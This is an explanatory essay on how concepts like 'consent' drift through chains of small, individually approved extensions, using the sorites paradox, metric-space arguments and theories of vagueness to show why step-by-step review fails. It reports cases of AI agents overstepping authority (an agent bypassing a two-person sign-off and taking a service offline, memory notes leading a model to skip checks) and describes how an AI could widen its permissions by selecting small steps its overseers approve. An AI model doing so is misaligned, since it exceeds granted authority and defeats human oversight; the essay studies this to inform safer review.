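# Concept drift through chains of plausible extensions, and why step-by-step review misses it

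## How a concept is extended one case at a time

Concept drift through chains of plausible extensions is a gradual widening of what a concept covers. Someone applies the concept to a new case because that case resembles an accepted one, then to another because it resembles the new one, and so on. Each decision can look reasonable, yet the last case may have little in common with the first. The pattern is familiar from law, regulation and the history of words. It matters for AI systems because they apply terms such as "harm", "consent" and "authorised" to many cases that no person looks at individually. Machine-learning engineers also use "concept drift" to mean a change over time in the data that a model has to predict.

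### An invented example

Suppose a company instructs an AI system to use people's personal data only with their consent. In case C0, the person receives notice of the use, answers a question about that particular use, actively says yes, and could refuse without losing anything. Each of the next four cases drops one of these features.

| Case | What happens | Features left | Differences from the case before | Differences from C0 |
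|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | The person hears of the use, answers a specific question with yes, and could refuse freely | Notice, specific question, active yes, free refusal | – | 0 |
| C1 | As C0, but refusing would cost the person the account | Notice, specific question, active yes | 1 | 1 |
| C2 | The person accepts general terms that include the use | Notice, active yes | 1 | 2 |
| C3 | The person keeps using the service after a notice | Notice | 1 | 3 |
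| C4 | A model predicts that the person would agree | None | 1 | 4 |

Each step is easy to defend. In C1 the person knew about the use and said yes to it, and people make agreements every day when refusing would leave them worse off. In C2 the person still said yes, and the terms covered the use. In C3 the person had notice and stayed, which is a choice of a sort. C4 looks like a bigger jump, but it is easier to defend after C3, where the system already inferred agreement from behaviour. A good prediction may be better evidence of what someone wants than the silence of a user who never opened the notice. That argument works only on a reviewer who has already accepted C3, not on someone who starts from C0.

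An *extension step* is one decision to apply a concept to a new case because it resembles a case already accepted. *Previous-step review* is oversight that compares each new case only with the case accepted just before it. In the example, a reviewer working this way finds one difference at each of the four steps, from C1 to C4, and has no more reason to object at the last than at the first. She might notice trouble if she counted the consent features that each new case shares with the previous one, since that number falls from three to zero. But the list of four features comes from C0, so a reviewer who uses it is already comparing the new case with the original.

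C0 is an *anchor example*, a positive or negative case fixed at the start to show what the concept does or does not cover. A negative anchor might be a person whose data the company used without any notice, and that anchor alone would count heavily against C4. *Displacement* is the distance between the newest accepted case and the anchor examples. *Path length* is the sum of the sizes of all the steps, whatever their direction. If each feature counts as one unit and C0 is the only anchor, both equal four when the system accepts C4. If the company then starts sending notices again, that step moves back toward C0, so displacement falls to three while path length rises to five.

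A *drift budget* is a limit set in advance on displacement or path length, beyond which the system stops extending the concept or refers the case to a human. With a budget of two units of displacement, the system could accept C2 on its own but not C3. *Re-anchoring* means replacing the original anchor examples with newer ones, which resets measured drift to zero. If the company made C2 its new standard example of consent, C4 would measure only two units away and fall within the same budget.

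### The heap

The underlying puzzle is the sorites paradox, named after *soros*, the Greek for heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), scholars usually credit it to Eubulides, a Megarian philosopher of the 4th century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain does not, then two do not, and after enough such steps, a million grains do not make a heap either. The argument also works in reverse, starting with a million grains and concluding that a single grain is a heap. Its force comes from *tolerance*, the principle that a small enough difference never changes whether a vague concept applies. In the version called the forced march, a speaker has to classify each item in the series in turn, and each answer seems to commit her to the next. The previous-step reviewer is in much the same position, except that her answers take effect.

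The consent example has fewer and larger steps than the heap example. They are easy to see, and a careful reviewer might well stop at C1. Real concepts often allow much finer steps, such as slightly worse consequences for refusing or a slightly vaguer question.

### Learning the wrong rule from the right examples

A system can also misread its original examples before any chain begins. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system competently pursues something other than what its training examples were meant to teach. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know beforehand. During training, the agent did well by following an expert bot that visited the spheres correctly. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too, steering skilfully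 around obstacles while collecting repeated penalties that it could observe.

The reward in this experiment was correct throughout, so the failure was not specification gaming, where a system exploits a flaw in the objective its designers wrote down. It was also not a plain loss of ability, which the researchers saw when they turned the agent's view upside down and it got stuck. The agent failed because "visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow the other bot" had led to the same behaviour in training. Shah and colleagues found a similar ambiguity with a language model, Gopher. They showed it ten examples of a dialogue in which the computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked for the value of 6.

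Training on consent could leave the same gap. If every approved example looks like C0 and every rejected one lacks all four features, then "all four features" and "at least one feature" fit the examples equally well. A system that had learned the second rule would accept C1, C2 and C3 without any chain of reasoning. More varied examples can help. In another of the experiments, an agent trained on short episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and the shields were no longer useful. An agent trained on longer episodes, which included stretches without monsters, largely stopped.

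Goal misgeneralisation is a single jump from training to a new setting. A chain also requires the decision on one case to influence the decision on the next.

### How an accepted case becomes a precedent

The most direct way to extend a concept case by case is through a memory of past cases. Case-based reasoning, an old branch of AI, works in four steps, which *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026) lists as retrieving similar cases, reusing their solutions, revising them to fit, and retaining the new experience. Each retained case can then be retrieved in later searches. Once the system has stored C1 as a case of consent, a search for cases like C2 will probably return C1 ahead of C0, because C1 is closer to C2.

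Records of past decisions strongly affect how language models decide new cases. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, gave a model a written policy, a request and three similar past cases, and changed only the decisions recorded for those cases. One request was for a refund on a computer game that had lost its advertised co-operative mode; the buyer had played for three hours, against a limit of two. The model approved the refund in none of six tries when the past cases were recorded as refused, and in all six when the same cases were recorded as approved. Over 65 borderline requests, switching the recorded decisions moved the approval rate by 41.7 percentage points. In a separate run, the shift was 43 points when the past cases were near-copies of the request and 9 points when they were near-copies of a different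 request. The larger shift is a concern for chains of extensions because each new case in a chain closely resembles the cases just before it.

The same experiments also found an opposing effect. With the recorded decisions hidden, past cases whose facts supported approval made the model approve 26.2 points less often than past cases whose facts supported refusal, perhaps because the request looked weaker beside them. A full C0 in the memory might therefore make approval of C3 less likely, even as its recorded "yes" makes approval more likely. Yao and colleagues chose the recorded decisions themselves, so they measured the strength of one link, not a series in which the model's own approvals accumulate. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, found that one correct earlier decision made a wrong decision on a look-alike case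 more likely.

Memory can also store a summary instead of the case itself, and the summary may be broader than what happened. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write notes to themselves for later sessions. During a low-stakes coding chore, a scripted user told the agent to stop asking for confirmation. On a five-level scale of scope, 93% of the 599 notes were broader than the instruction, by about two levels on average. Many turned a remark about one task into a standing rule. With such notes loaded, Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped a needed check in 66 to 81% of simulated high-stakes episodes, compared with under 1% with no memory. Raw transcripts of the same sessions usually did less harm than the notes, though not on every kind of task. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the consent example because it concerns permission, but it shows one large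 step rather than a series of small ones.

Repetition could add steps to the chain. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) traces false permissions in agents' memories partly to the memory writer treating a restatement as a change in what the agent is allowed to do. The component that later acts has only the stored record, not the original history, so it can follow the record faithfully and still exceed its authority.

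A concept can also widen through training labels that a model produces. *J-Zero* (2026) describes a loop in which one part sets tasks, another solves them, and a judge learns from preference labels generated inside the loop. If a judge's verdict on C1 became a training label, the next version of the judge would start from a wider idea of consent. The *J-Zero* results give some reason not to assume that this must happen. For one of its two kinds of training pair, an outside model agreed with the loop's labels in more than 60% of comparisons at every round, and the judge improved on an independent benchmark. But that level of agreement leaves room for error, and the labels concerned the quality of answers, not the boundary of a concept.

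A third path is through successor models, when an earlier model writes or grades the examples a later one learns from. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) uses the term "evaluator drift" for changes in the criteria by which a self-improving system judges its own updates. It also warns that findings about the wide effects of narrow training do not by themselves establish drift across updates. A forum post, *Value drift threat models*, imagines a line of AI systems in which each successor has a different concept of what care for humans means. This is a conjecture about values, so it is more a related idea than an example of concept widening.

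### Three sources of a chain

Precedent explains how accepting one extension leads to accepting the next, but not why the extensions move in the direction they do. That direction has at least three sources, and each gives a reviewer something different to be suspicious of.

Some chains come from honest analogy, when somebody has to decide new cases that the original examples never settled. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that AI systems will often have to extend human concepts to unfamiliar cases, and that there may be no single correct way to do it. His example is whether existing moral practice permits medical experiments on pigs. The concept of consent is open in the same way. *The Specification Trap* (2025) distinguishes consent as explicit approval from consent as a choice free of manipulation, which coincide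 in ordinary cases but may not in new ones. The step from C0 to C1 is similar, since it keeps the explicit approval but drops the freedom from manipulation. A person acting in good faith could either take that step or refuse it.

Other chains come from pressure, when a goal benefits from a wider concept and borderline cases keep being decided in that goal's favor. The company in the example gets more data at every step, which would bias its decisions even if nobody planned to reach C4. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), coding agents more readily abandoned constraints that opposed values they held strongly, and violations tended to increase over time, particularly under pressure. This evidence is indirect because it concerns the pressure and not the widening of a concept, since an agent can break a constraint without stretching a concept.

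Incident records have a similar limit. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 documented failures of deployed agents and put 44 under "overextension of delegated authority", where permission given for one purpose is gradually extended to broader activities. In one of them, an Amazon coding agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the two-person sign-off normally required for production changes, and took a cloud service offline for about 13 hours. The permission plainly reached too far, but it is much harder to tell from such reports whether any system reasoned its way there by comparing cases.

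The remaining source is deliberate choice. Someone who knows how the reviewer works can choose steps that all point the same way and are each small enough to approve. Greek Sceptics used the heap argument this way in debate, against the Stoics' claims to knowledge. Wang and colleagues describe a looser modern parallel, an office vending business whose customers repeatedly persuaded a Claude agent to cut prices and give away stock until the business went broke. The agent drifted from its profit goal and no concept widened, but the customers did win their concessions a little at a time. An AI system seeking wider permissions could in principle do the same to its overseers. Under previous-step review, the reviewer can't tell such a chain from one built in good faith, because they never see the pattern of the steps.

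Little research addresses this failure directly. The nearest earlier work in AI alignment is probably *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer on how a system can safely extend a concept defined in one context to a more general one. A chain of individually approved extensions is a narrower problem. Research on permission in agents might have filled the gap, but it is sparse too. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, found that only 72 of 435 works dealt with authority, and it found almost no mechanisms for letting a permission expire. The evidence therefore has to come from several fields. Philosophers have studied vague concepts, psychologists have studied how people judge gradual change, and lawyers and linguists have records of concepts that grew by analogy. One of the longest institutional records comes from US medical device law, under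 which a manufacturer can compare a new device with an earlier one, its *predicate*.

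## Why checking each step against the last cannot limit total drift

Previous-step review fails because "similar enough" is not transitive. A can be similar enough to B, and B to C, without A being similar enough to C. Suppose three cases lie on a line at 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and two cases count as similar enough when they are at most 0.1 apart. The middle case is similar enough to both of the others, but those two are 0.2 apart and fail the test. A reviewer who compares each case only with the one before it will approve the third case, though she would have rejected it if she had compared it with the first.

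### A limit that grows with every step

Mathematicians call a measure of distance a *metric* if it meets a few simple conditions. Only a point's distance to itself is zero, distance is the same in both directions, and a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The condition about detours is the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). Semmes, in *A beginner's guide to analysis on metric spaces*, extends it to a whole chain by applying it repeatedly. If ε is the largest step that the reviewer allows, then for a chain of cases from x₀ to xₙ

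d(x₀, xₙ) ≤ d(x₀, x₁) + d(x₁, x₂) + … + d(xₙ₋₁, xₙ) ≤ nε

With x₀ as the only anchor example, the left side is displacement and the sum in the middle is path length. Displacement can't exceed path length, which can't exceed the number of steps times ε.

This is the only limit the reviewer's rule places on displacement, and it rises by ε with every approval. A chain that doubles back stays far below it, but steps of size ε that all point the same way along a line reach it exactly, so limiting each step can't by itself guarantee a lower total. Sometimes a chain ends for reasons unrelated to the review, as in the consent example, where displacement stopped at four because the company had no more features to drop.

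### Chains in a space without gaps

Choosing a very small ε cannot guarantee that the last case stays near the first in a *connected* space, which roughly means one that is all in one piece. In a connected metric space, a finite chain joins any two points, however small the largest permitted step. Semmes calls such a chain an ε-chain.

If ε-chains from some starting case could not reach every case, each unreachable case would lie more than ε from every reachable one, because otherwise one more step would reach it. A gap wider than ε would then separate the reachable cases from the rest. Only such a gap can stop a chain, and a connected space has none, so ε-chains from any starting case can reach every other case, whatever the step limit ε.

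The converse also holds, since no ε-chain can cross a gap wider than ε. Previous-step review therefore confines a concept exactly when such a gap separates the cases the concept can reach from the rest. The argument does not require full connectedness. Semmes gives the example of the rational numbers, which are not connected because numbers such as √2 are missing, although arbitrarily small steps join any two of them. Real cases are also separate items and do not form a continuum, so whether review can confine a concept depends on whether any gap between them is wider than the reviewer tolerates.

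Without such gaps, a stricter reviewer delays drift but does not limit how far it can go. Drifting a distance D takes at least D/ε steps, so halving ε doubles the minimum number of steps. The delay helps if each step needs a new real case, or if someone does a fuller audit every few months. It helps much less when an AI system decides thousands of cases a day.

The same result holds for concepts that have no obvious scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a sorites series needs an ordering along a dimension that decides whether the word applies, such as height for "tall". Neither "game" nor "consent" has a single such dimension. Zach Weber and Mark Colyvan's "A Topological Sorites" (2010) gives a version of the argument that doesn't need one. Dean's *On the reverse philosophy of the sorites paradox* (2022) uses "game" as the example and condenses the argument to the claim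 that if the space is connected and the classification is locally constant, then the classification is globally constant. "Locally constant" means that every case has some neighbourhood in which all cases get the same verdict, which is tolerance stated without a measure of distance. A tolerant concept that applies to one case in a connected space therefore applies to every case in it.

Rizza (2013), in *Deconstructing a topological sorites*, suggests that the argument may instead show that sorites paradoxes cannot arise in a cohesive space at all. One could then say that a concept with a boundary in such a space was never tolerant everywhere. The disagreement makes little difference to a reviewer. If tolerance holds, approving every small step is correct, and those steps can extend the concept to every case in the space. If it fails, some cases very close together fall on opposite sides of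 the boundary, and a reviewer who approves every small step will approve the one that crosses it.

### Directed and random steps

Suppose every step has size 0.08, the reviewer rejects any step larger than 0.1, and the concept stops applying at a distance of 0.5 from the original case. The reviewer rejects nothing. If all the steps point the same way, the distance from the original case is 0.48 after six steps and 0.56 after seven, so the chain crosses the boundary at the seventh step.

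Steps in random directions partly cancel. If the directions are independent, the average squared displacement after n steps is n × 0.08², because the terms that link different steps average out to zero. The root-mean-square displacement is therefore 0.08 × √n, which reaches 0.5 after about 39 steps, since (0.5/0.08)² ≈ 39. Individual chains vary a good deal around this typical figure. On a line where each step is equally likely to go left or right, one chain in 64 takes its first seven steps in the same direction.

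A tight step limit protects fairly well against random chains but poorly against directed ones. If the reviewer's limit and the steps both shrink to a tenth of their size, a directed chain needs 63 steps to cross the boundary, nine times as many as before. A random chain needs about 3,900, a hundred times as many as before.

An extender can also turn random steps into directed ones by choosing among them. Suppose cases lie on a line, and each candidate for the next step is equally likely to move toward the extender's goal or away from it. The extender prepares several candidates and submits one that moves toward the goal, if any does.

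| Candidates per step | Chance that at least one helps | Average number of steps to cross the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 14 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 9.3 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 7.5 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 7.0 |

With only one candidate per step, the chain makes no progress toward the goal on average. With two, it crosses in 14 steps, and with five it is almost as fast as a fully directed chain. If the extender can also submit nothing when no candidate helps, it needs exactly seven submissions, even if it prepares candidates one at a time and discards half of them. The reviewer sees seven steps of 0.08, each within her limit, and never sees the discarded candidates.

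A company that tries several readings of "consent" and keeps those that bring in more data is selecting in this way. The effect would be weaker if cases varied along many independent dimensions, because most random candidates would then barely move toward or away from the goal. But an extender that can deliberately construct a candidate that serves the goal doesn't have to rely on chance.

A reviewer who could see the chain's whole history could often tell that its steps had been selected. A directed chain has a path length of 0.56 when it crosses the boundary, equal to its displacement. The random chain typically has a displacement of 0.5 after a path length of about 3.1. A reviewer who sees only one pair of cases at a time knows neither the chain's path length nor its displacement.

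### Accumulated error is a different problem

Drift is easy to confuse with another well-known weakness of long chains of decisions, which is that the chance of at least one error grows with each decision. If a system makes 50 independent decisions, each with a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. On average, one of the 50 is wrong.

Greater accuracy fixes this. At 99.9% per decision, the chance of a perfect run rises to 95%. But greater accuracy would not help the reviewer in the drift example, because she makes no mistakes by her own rule. All seven steps are smaller than 0.1, and even if she measured each to ten decimal places, the last case would still lie at 0.56. An auditor who rechecked a sample of steps would eventually find the wrong decision among the 50, but no error among the seven.

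The two problems can occur together. If the reviewer once mistakes a step of 0.3 for one of 0.1, she still measures the next case from the new position, so her later checks won't reveal the 0.2 she missed, even if they are all accurate.

### When previous-step review does work

The proof about ε-chains also shows that checking each step works if every case inside the concept lies more than ε from every case outside it, because no chain of approved steps can then leave the concept. *On the Gauss image problem* (2023) includes a more general lemma, which states that for any fixed step size, a compact metric space (roughly, one that is bounded and includes its own edges) divides into finitely many parts, and steps below that size never lead from one part to another. A smaller step limit helps because it makes more gaps too wide to cross.

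But gaps between cases tend to fill up. If each feature of consent is either present or absent, a reviewer who allows less than one unit of difference blocks C1, in which the person loses the account for refusing. But a company can attach a short delay to refusal, then a longer one, then a small fee, and so on up to the loss of the account. New technology produces intermediate cases unintentionally, and an extender can construct one to bridge a gap. The reviewer therefore needs a gap among all the cases that could arise, because a gap among those she has seen so far may not last.

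A fixed system of categories gives stronger protection against drift. Semmes describes *ultrametrics*, distances that satisfy d(x, z) ≤ max(d(x, y), d(y, z)). Under this rule, a chain of any length whose steps are at most ε ends at most ε from its start. Distance on a family tree is an ultrametric if it measures how far back two members' lines meet. "Similar enough" is then transitive. For example, if A is in the same genus as B, and B is in the same genus as C, then A and C are in the same genus. A reviewer with such a tree could safely compare each case only with the last. However, someone still has to place each new case on a branch, and drift can return if they place it by its resemblance to the last one.

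Previous-step review also works if the steps shrink fast enough. If the first step is 0.08 and each later step is half the size of the one before, the chain can never go further than 0.16. If each step is 90% of the one before, the sum approaches 0.8, and a directed chain crosses the 0.5 boundary at the tenth step. To stay within 0.5, each step has to be at most 84% of the previous one. Approaching zero is not enough, because the sum of 0.08, 0.08/2, 0.08/3 and so on has no upper limit and passes 0.5 at step 291.

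There is little reason to expect steps to shrink by themselves. In the consent example, C4 was easier to defend after C3 than it would have been at the start, which suggests that later steps may even grow. A reviewer could impose a shrinking limit, but she would have to remember how much of it earlier steps had used, which amounts to spreading a drift budget over the chain.

Complaints from users, a higher court, or retraining on the original examples may also pull the concept back toward its starting point. Suppose that before each new step, the concept moves back by a fixed fraction of its current displacement. With directed steps of 0.08, displacement then levels off at 0.08 divided by that fraction. A pull of 20% keeps it below 0.4, while a pull of 10% lets it approach 0.8, well past the boundary of 0.5. Keeping a directed chain within the boundary takes a pull of at least 16%. For random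 steps, a pull of about 1.3% is enough to keep the root-mean-square displacement at 0.5. A correction strong enough for random drift can therefore be far too weak when every step goes in the same direction. The correction also has to pull toward the original concept, because retraining on recent decisions would only hold the concept where it had already drifted.

The remaining condition is that the reviewer remembers the original case and rejects any case more than a fixed distance from it. Total drift then can't exceed that distance, however many steps the chain takes. This is a different method from previous-step review, and some similar methods don't limit total drift. Suppose she compares each new case with all of the last five and requires it to lie within 0.1 of every one. The chain can then move at most 0.1 in any five consecutive steps, so it needs at least 21 steps to reach 0.5.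 Remembering more of the recent cases slows the drift but doesn't limit it unless the original is always among the cases she compares.

Even that can fail if she remembers the original only as part of an average. Suppose she accepts any case within 0.1 of the average of all the cases accepted so far, including the first. If an extender always goes as far as the rule allows, each accepted case moves the average outward, and the next can lie 0.1 beyond the new average. The drift slows but has no limit. It passes 0.5 at the 83rd step, compared with the sixth under previous-step review with the same 0.1 limit per step.

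### Whether similarity behaves like distance

All these calculations treat dissimilarity as a distance. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, questioned whether human judgements fit that model. These judgements are often asymmetric. People judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. Tversky also adapted an example from the psychologist William James to cast doubt on the triangle inequality. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. The distance from Jamaica to Russia therefore seems larger than the two steps combined, which the triangle inequality rules out.

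Tversky did not claim that this refuted the triangle inequality. Ratings of dissimilarity have no natural zero, and adding a large enough constant to all of them makes the inequality hold. Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, point out that later writers often overlooked his caution. They derived a testable version from a rule proposed by the psychologist Roger Shepard, according to which similarity falls exponentially as distance grows. Sums of distances then become products of similarities, and the triangle inequality becomes

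Sim(A, C) ≥ Sim(A, B) × Sim(B, C)

with similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if this holds, the protection it gives wears away quickly. When each case has a similarity of 0.9 to the one before, the guaranteed similarity between the last case and the first is only 0.12 after 20 steps.

Yearsley and colleagues then analysed similarity ratings from 388 people. Some rated 19 sets of three countries, and the others rated 21 sets of three other things, such as feather, fur and bear. Random ratings would break the rule about 25% of the time. People broke it significantly more often than that in 4 of the country sets and 10 of the others. For Jamaica, Cuba and Russia, one of the 4 country sets, 41% of participants broke the rule. The overall result for countries was no longer significant when the researchers left out ratings that made a violation impossible. The experiment is good evidence that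 the inequality can fail in human judgement, but it doesn't show how often, because the researchers chose sets in which they expected violations.

These failures strengthen the case against previous-step review. The nε limit depends on the triangle inequality, which prevents two steps of at most ε from adding up to more than 2ε. When the inequality fails, two such steps can exceed 2ε. In the Jamaica example, this happens because the basis of comparison changes from geography to politics halfway through. An extender can change the basis in the same way, by defending one step on the ground that the person still said yes and the next on the ground that the person still had notice.

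The gap between the small steps and the whole change may also depend on how many features change. Tversky and Gati (1982), in *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality*, derived a prediction that when two objects differ on two separate dimensions, people see them as less alike than the differences on each dimension would suggest. If judgements of consent work like that, a company that drops one feature at a time causes less alarm in total than one that drops them all at once. Squared distance, one of Semmes's examples of a measure that breaks the triangle inequality, shows how large the gap can get. Moving from 0 to 1 in a single step gives a squared distance of 1, but ten steps of 0.1 give 0.01 each, or 0.1 altogether. By taking ever smaller steps, someone extending a concept could make the measured path length as small as they liked and still arrive at the same place.

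Tversky's own model of similarity gives previous-step review a better chance. It replaces distances with lists of features. Objects a and b, with feature sets A and B, have the similarity

S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

where f measures how much a set of features matters, and the weights θ, α and β determine how much shared and unshared features count. Take the four consent features from the earlier example, let each count as one, and set θ to 1 and the other two weights to ½. The similarity of each case to the one before is then 2.5 for C1, 1.5 for C2, 0.5 for C3 and −0.5 for C4. A reviewer who required a score of at least 1 would stop the chain at C3, although each step changes only one feature.

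Her success depends on keeping the same feature list, which retains information about the original case because it was drawn up at the start. Tversky notes that people draw up a limited list of relevant features for the task in front of them. A reviewer who starts a new list when she compares C4 with C3 may notice that both infer agreement without asking and that neither interrupts the user. Adding these two features raises the score for C4 from −0.5 to 1.5, and it passes.

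The core of the argument needs no measure of similarity. Bell's *The Paradox of the Heap* sets out the paradox using only a relation of indistinguishability. If a property always passes between indistinguishable items, it passes along any sequence in which each item is indistinguishable from the next. The same reasoning applies if we replace "indistinguishable" with "close enough for the reviewer to approve the step". The concept can then spread to every case that a sequence of approvable steps leads to, whatever the reviewer's reasons for approving each one. The spread is limited only if some cases can't be reached by any such sequence, and she can't tell whether there are any by looking at one pair.

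Nearness does not have to be symmetric either. In *A note on the reverse mathematics of the sorites*, Dzhafarov (2016) gives every case its own sets of nearby cases, and one case can be near another without the reverse being true. Two cases are connected if, whichever single set one picks for each case, a finite chain of overlapping sets links them. If two connected cases get different verdicts, then for at least one case, every set of nearby cases, however small, contains differing verdicts. Ehtibar and Damir Dzhafarov's *Sorites without vagueness I* (2010) applies this approach to any system that responds to inputs, including a gadget or a set of linguistic rules, so it also covers an automated reviewer with exact thresholds. The theorem shows that tolerance fails at some case but does not identify which one, and theories of vagueness disagree about whether a precise location exists.

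## Which step is wrong? Answers from theories of vagueness

If a concept has spread from clear cases to clear non-cases, something went wrong on the way, and a reviewer would like to know at which step. Philosophers have long asked this about the heap. Counting down from a million grains, the argument has a million premises:

- (1) 1,000,000 grains make a heap.
- (2) If 1,000,000 grains make a heap, then 999,999 grains do.
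- (3) If 999,999 grains make a heap, then 999,998 grains do.
- … and so on, down to …
- (1,000,000) If 2 grains make a heap, then 1 grain does.
- Conclusion: 1 grain makes a heap.

Premise (1) is true and the conclusion is false. The argument uses only one rule of inference, which goes from "p" and "if p, then q" to "q". Anyone who trusts that rule has to find fault with at least one of the "if" premises, yet none of them looks faulty.

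The consent chain has the same form, with five premises: C0 is consent, if C0 is consent then C1 is, and so on up to C4. A series with finer steps is harder to judge. Suppose the company charges people for refusing, and the charge rises from nothing to $1,000, one cent at a time. People are free to refuse when refusing costs nothing but not when it costs $1,000, so they lose that freedom somewhere in those 100,000 steps.

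### Why no single step looks wrong

Crispin Wright introduced the term "tolerance" in *On the Coherence of Vague Predicates* (1975), where he argues for the principle from how people learn and use words. They judge heaps at a glance, so a difference too small to notice at a glance can't affect whether the word applies. They learn colour words from samples and then rely on memory, so a difference too slight to remember can't matter either. "Child" is tolerant for a moral reason. Adults have duties that children don't, and it would be unfair for someone to acquire them between one heartbeat and the next. "Consent" is similar because it separates permitted uses of data from forbidden ones, and it seems unfair for permission to depend on one cent.

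Wright considers the reply that vague words have boundaries which nobody has got round to settling. Similarly, if two neighbouring states haven't agreed on a border, a single step may still take a traveller from one to the other. Wright rejects the comparison because he thinks the purposes of vague words give us a reason not to draw any line.

Giving up tolerance also creates a problem. If tolerance fails for the refusal charge, there must be a smallest charge that takes away a person's freedom to refuse, say $17.42, and nothing in the purpose of the concept explains why $17.41 would leave that person free. Wright kept tolerance and concluded that the rules for such words are incoherent. He suggested that people manage to use the words anyway, much as a tax system with loopholes can work if citizens don't exploit them. On this analogy, someone who deliberately extends a concept step by step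 is exploiting a loophole.

One point in the same article counts directly against previous-step review. An instruction to apply a word to things "like this" does not cover things that are merely like something that is like this. So learning "consent" from C0 does not entitle a reviewer to accept C2 because it resembles C1. This does not remove tolerance for every word. If examples teach the whole meaning of a word, as Wright thinks they do for "red", the word must apply equally to any two things that look exactly alike, and a series of patches can run from red to orange with each looking just like the next. But charges of $17.41 and $17.42 are easy to tell apart, so this reasoning does not apply to them. The tolerance of "consent" rests on fairness, which is a reason not to make much depend on one small difference but does not justify ignoring 100,000 of them.

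### A boundary that nobody can find

Epistemicists hold that exactly one of the "if" premises is false and that nobody can discover which. Timothy Williamson, in his book *Vagueness*, argues that removing one particular grain turns a heap into a non-heap, and that vagueness is our ignorance of which grain. This contradicts what Wright (1994), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, describes as the usual view, that the blur at the edge of a concept is real.

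Williamson explains this ignorance with a margin for error. A reviewer can know that a $10.00 charge leaves people free only if a $10.01 charge does too, since otherwise she would be right by luck. Her knowledge therefore stops short of the boundary, and if she approved only charges she knew left people free, she would never cross it. But knowing what she knows also requires a margin, so she can't tell exactly where to stop.

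Larger steps help her because they let her compare cases that are far apart. She may know that C0 is consent and that C3 is not, so she can infer that a false step lies between them.

The main objection to epistemicism is that nothing seems able to fix the boundary at one cent rather than the next. Williamson answers that the way people use a word fixes its boundary, although nobody can work out how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that this makes the boundary, the patterns of use that fix it, and the way they fix it all unknowable. Williamson argues that no theory can calculate meanings from facts about use, so it is unfair to demand this of epistemicists alone. If he is right, a reviewer who approves every charge makes exactly one false step, but no later audit could identify it.

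### Some step, but no particular one

*Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Kit Fine, 1975) is the classic defence of supervaluationism. The theory starts from the idea that people could make a vague word precise in many acceptable ways, and that ordinary usage doesn't determine which one to use. On this view, a statement is true if it is true under all of them, false if it is false under all of them, and otherwise neither.

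Suppose "free to refuse" can acceptably be made precise in 4,501 ways, each setting the highest permitted charge at a different whole-cent amount from $5.00 to $50.00. A person facing a $2 charge is then free to refuse, a person facing a $60 charge is not, and for a $20 charge there is no answer. Some step is false on every one of these ways, because each has a last permitted charge, so it is true that some step is false. But each step in the doubtful range is false on only one way and true on all the others, so it is not true of any particular step that it is false. If the reviewer approves the whole series, she has made a mistake, but nobody can truthfully say which approval was mistaken.

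Critics object that "some charge is the last permitted one" sounds like the sharp boundary that supervaluationists wanted to avoid. Supervaluationists reply that a sharp boundary would require "this charge is the last" to be true of a particular charge. They must then accept that "some charge is the last" can be true when no instance of it is. Rosanna Keefe, who defends the theory, accepts this consequence because she thinks the theory does better than its rivals overall. Another difficulty is that the limits of $5 and $50 are themselves vague, so the theory replaces one vague boundary with two.

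*Intuitionism and the Sorites Paradox* (Wright, 2019) instead draws on intuitionist mathematics, which does not assume that a statement is true or false when there may be no proof either way. In intuitionist logic, one can deny that every step is safe without asserting that some step is unsafe. This avoids the unexplained boundary but gives a reviewer nothing to look for.

### A little truth lost each time

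Degree theorists allow a statement to be partly true, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a standard version, which goes back to the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, "if p, then q" is fully true unless q is less true than p, in which case its truth is 1 minus the difference. If each of the four features of consent counts for a quarter, the truth of "this is consent" falls in steps of 0.25, from 1 for C0 to 0 for C4, and each of the four "if" premises is 0.75 true. In the series of charges, if the truth falls evenly, each "if" premise is 0.99999 true.

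On this account, every premise falls slightly short of full truth, though none is simply false, and the shortfalls add up. Some degree theorists also consider the argument invalid. On one definition, an argument is valid only if its conclusion is at least as true as its least true premise. Here the premises are all nearly true, but the conclusion has a value of 0.

Under degree theories, a reviewer who looks for the bad step will find that each step lowers the degree of truth by the same amount. She could find the total loss by adding up these reductions from the start, which makes degree theories the most useful of the four for measuring drift. However, it is hard to say how the degrees should be assigned. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, points out that for words with several dimensions, it is open which features matter and how to weigh them. If one person says yes to a specific question because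 she would lose her account by refusing, and another freely accepts general terms, there may be no fact about which of them consents more. Nicholas Smith's version of the theory partly answers this objection by allowing many acceptable assignments of degrees.

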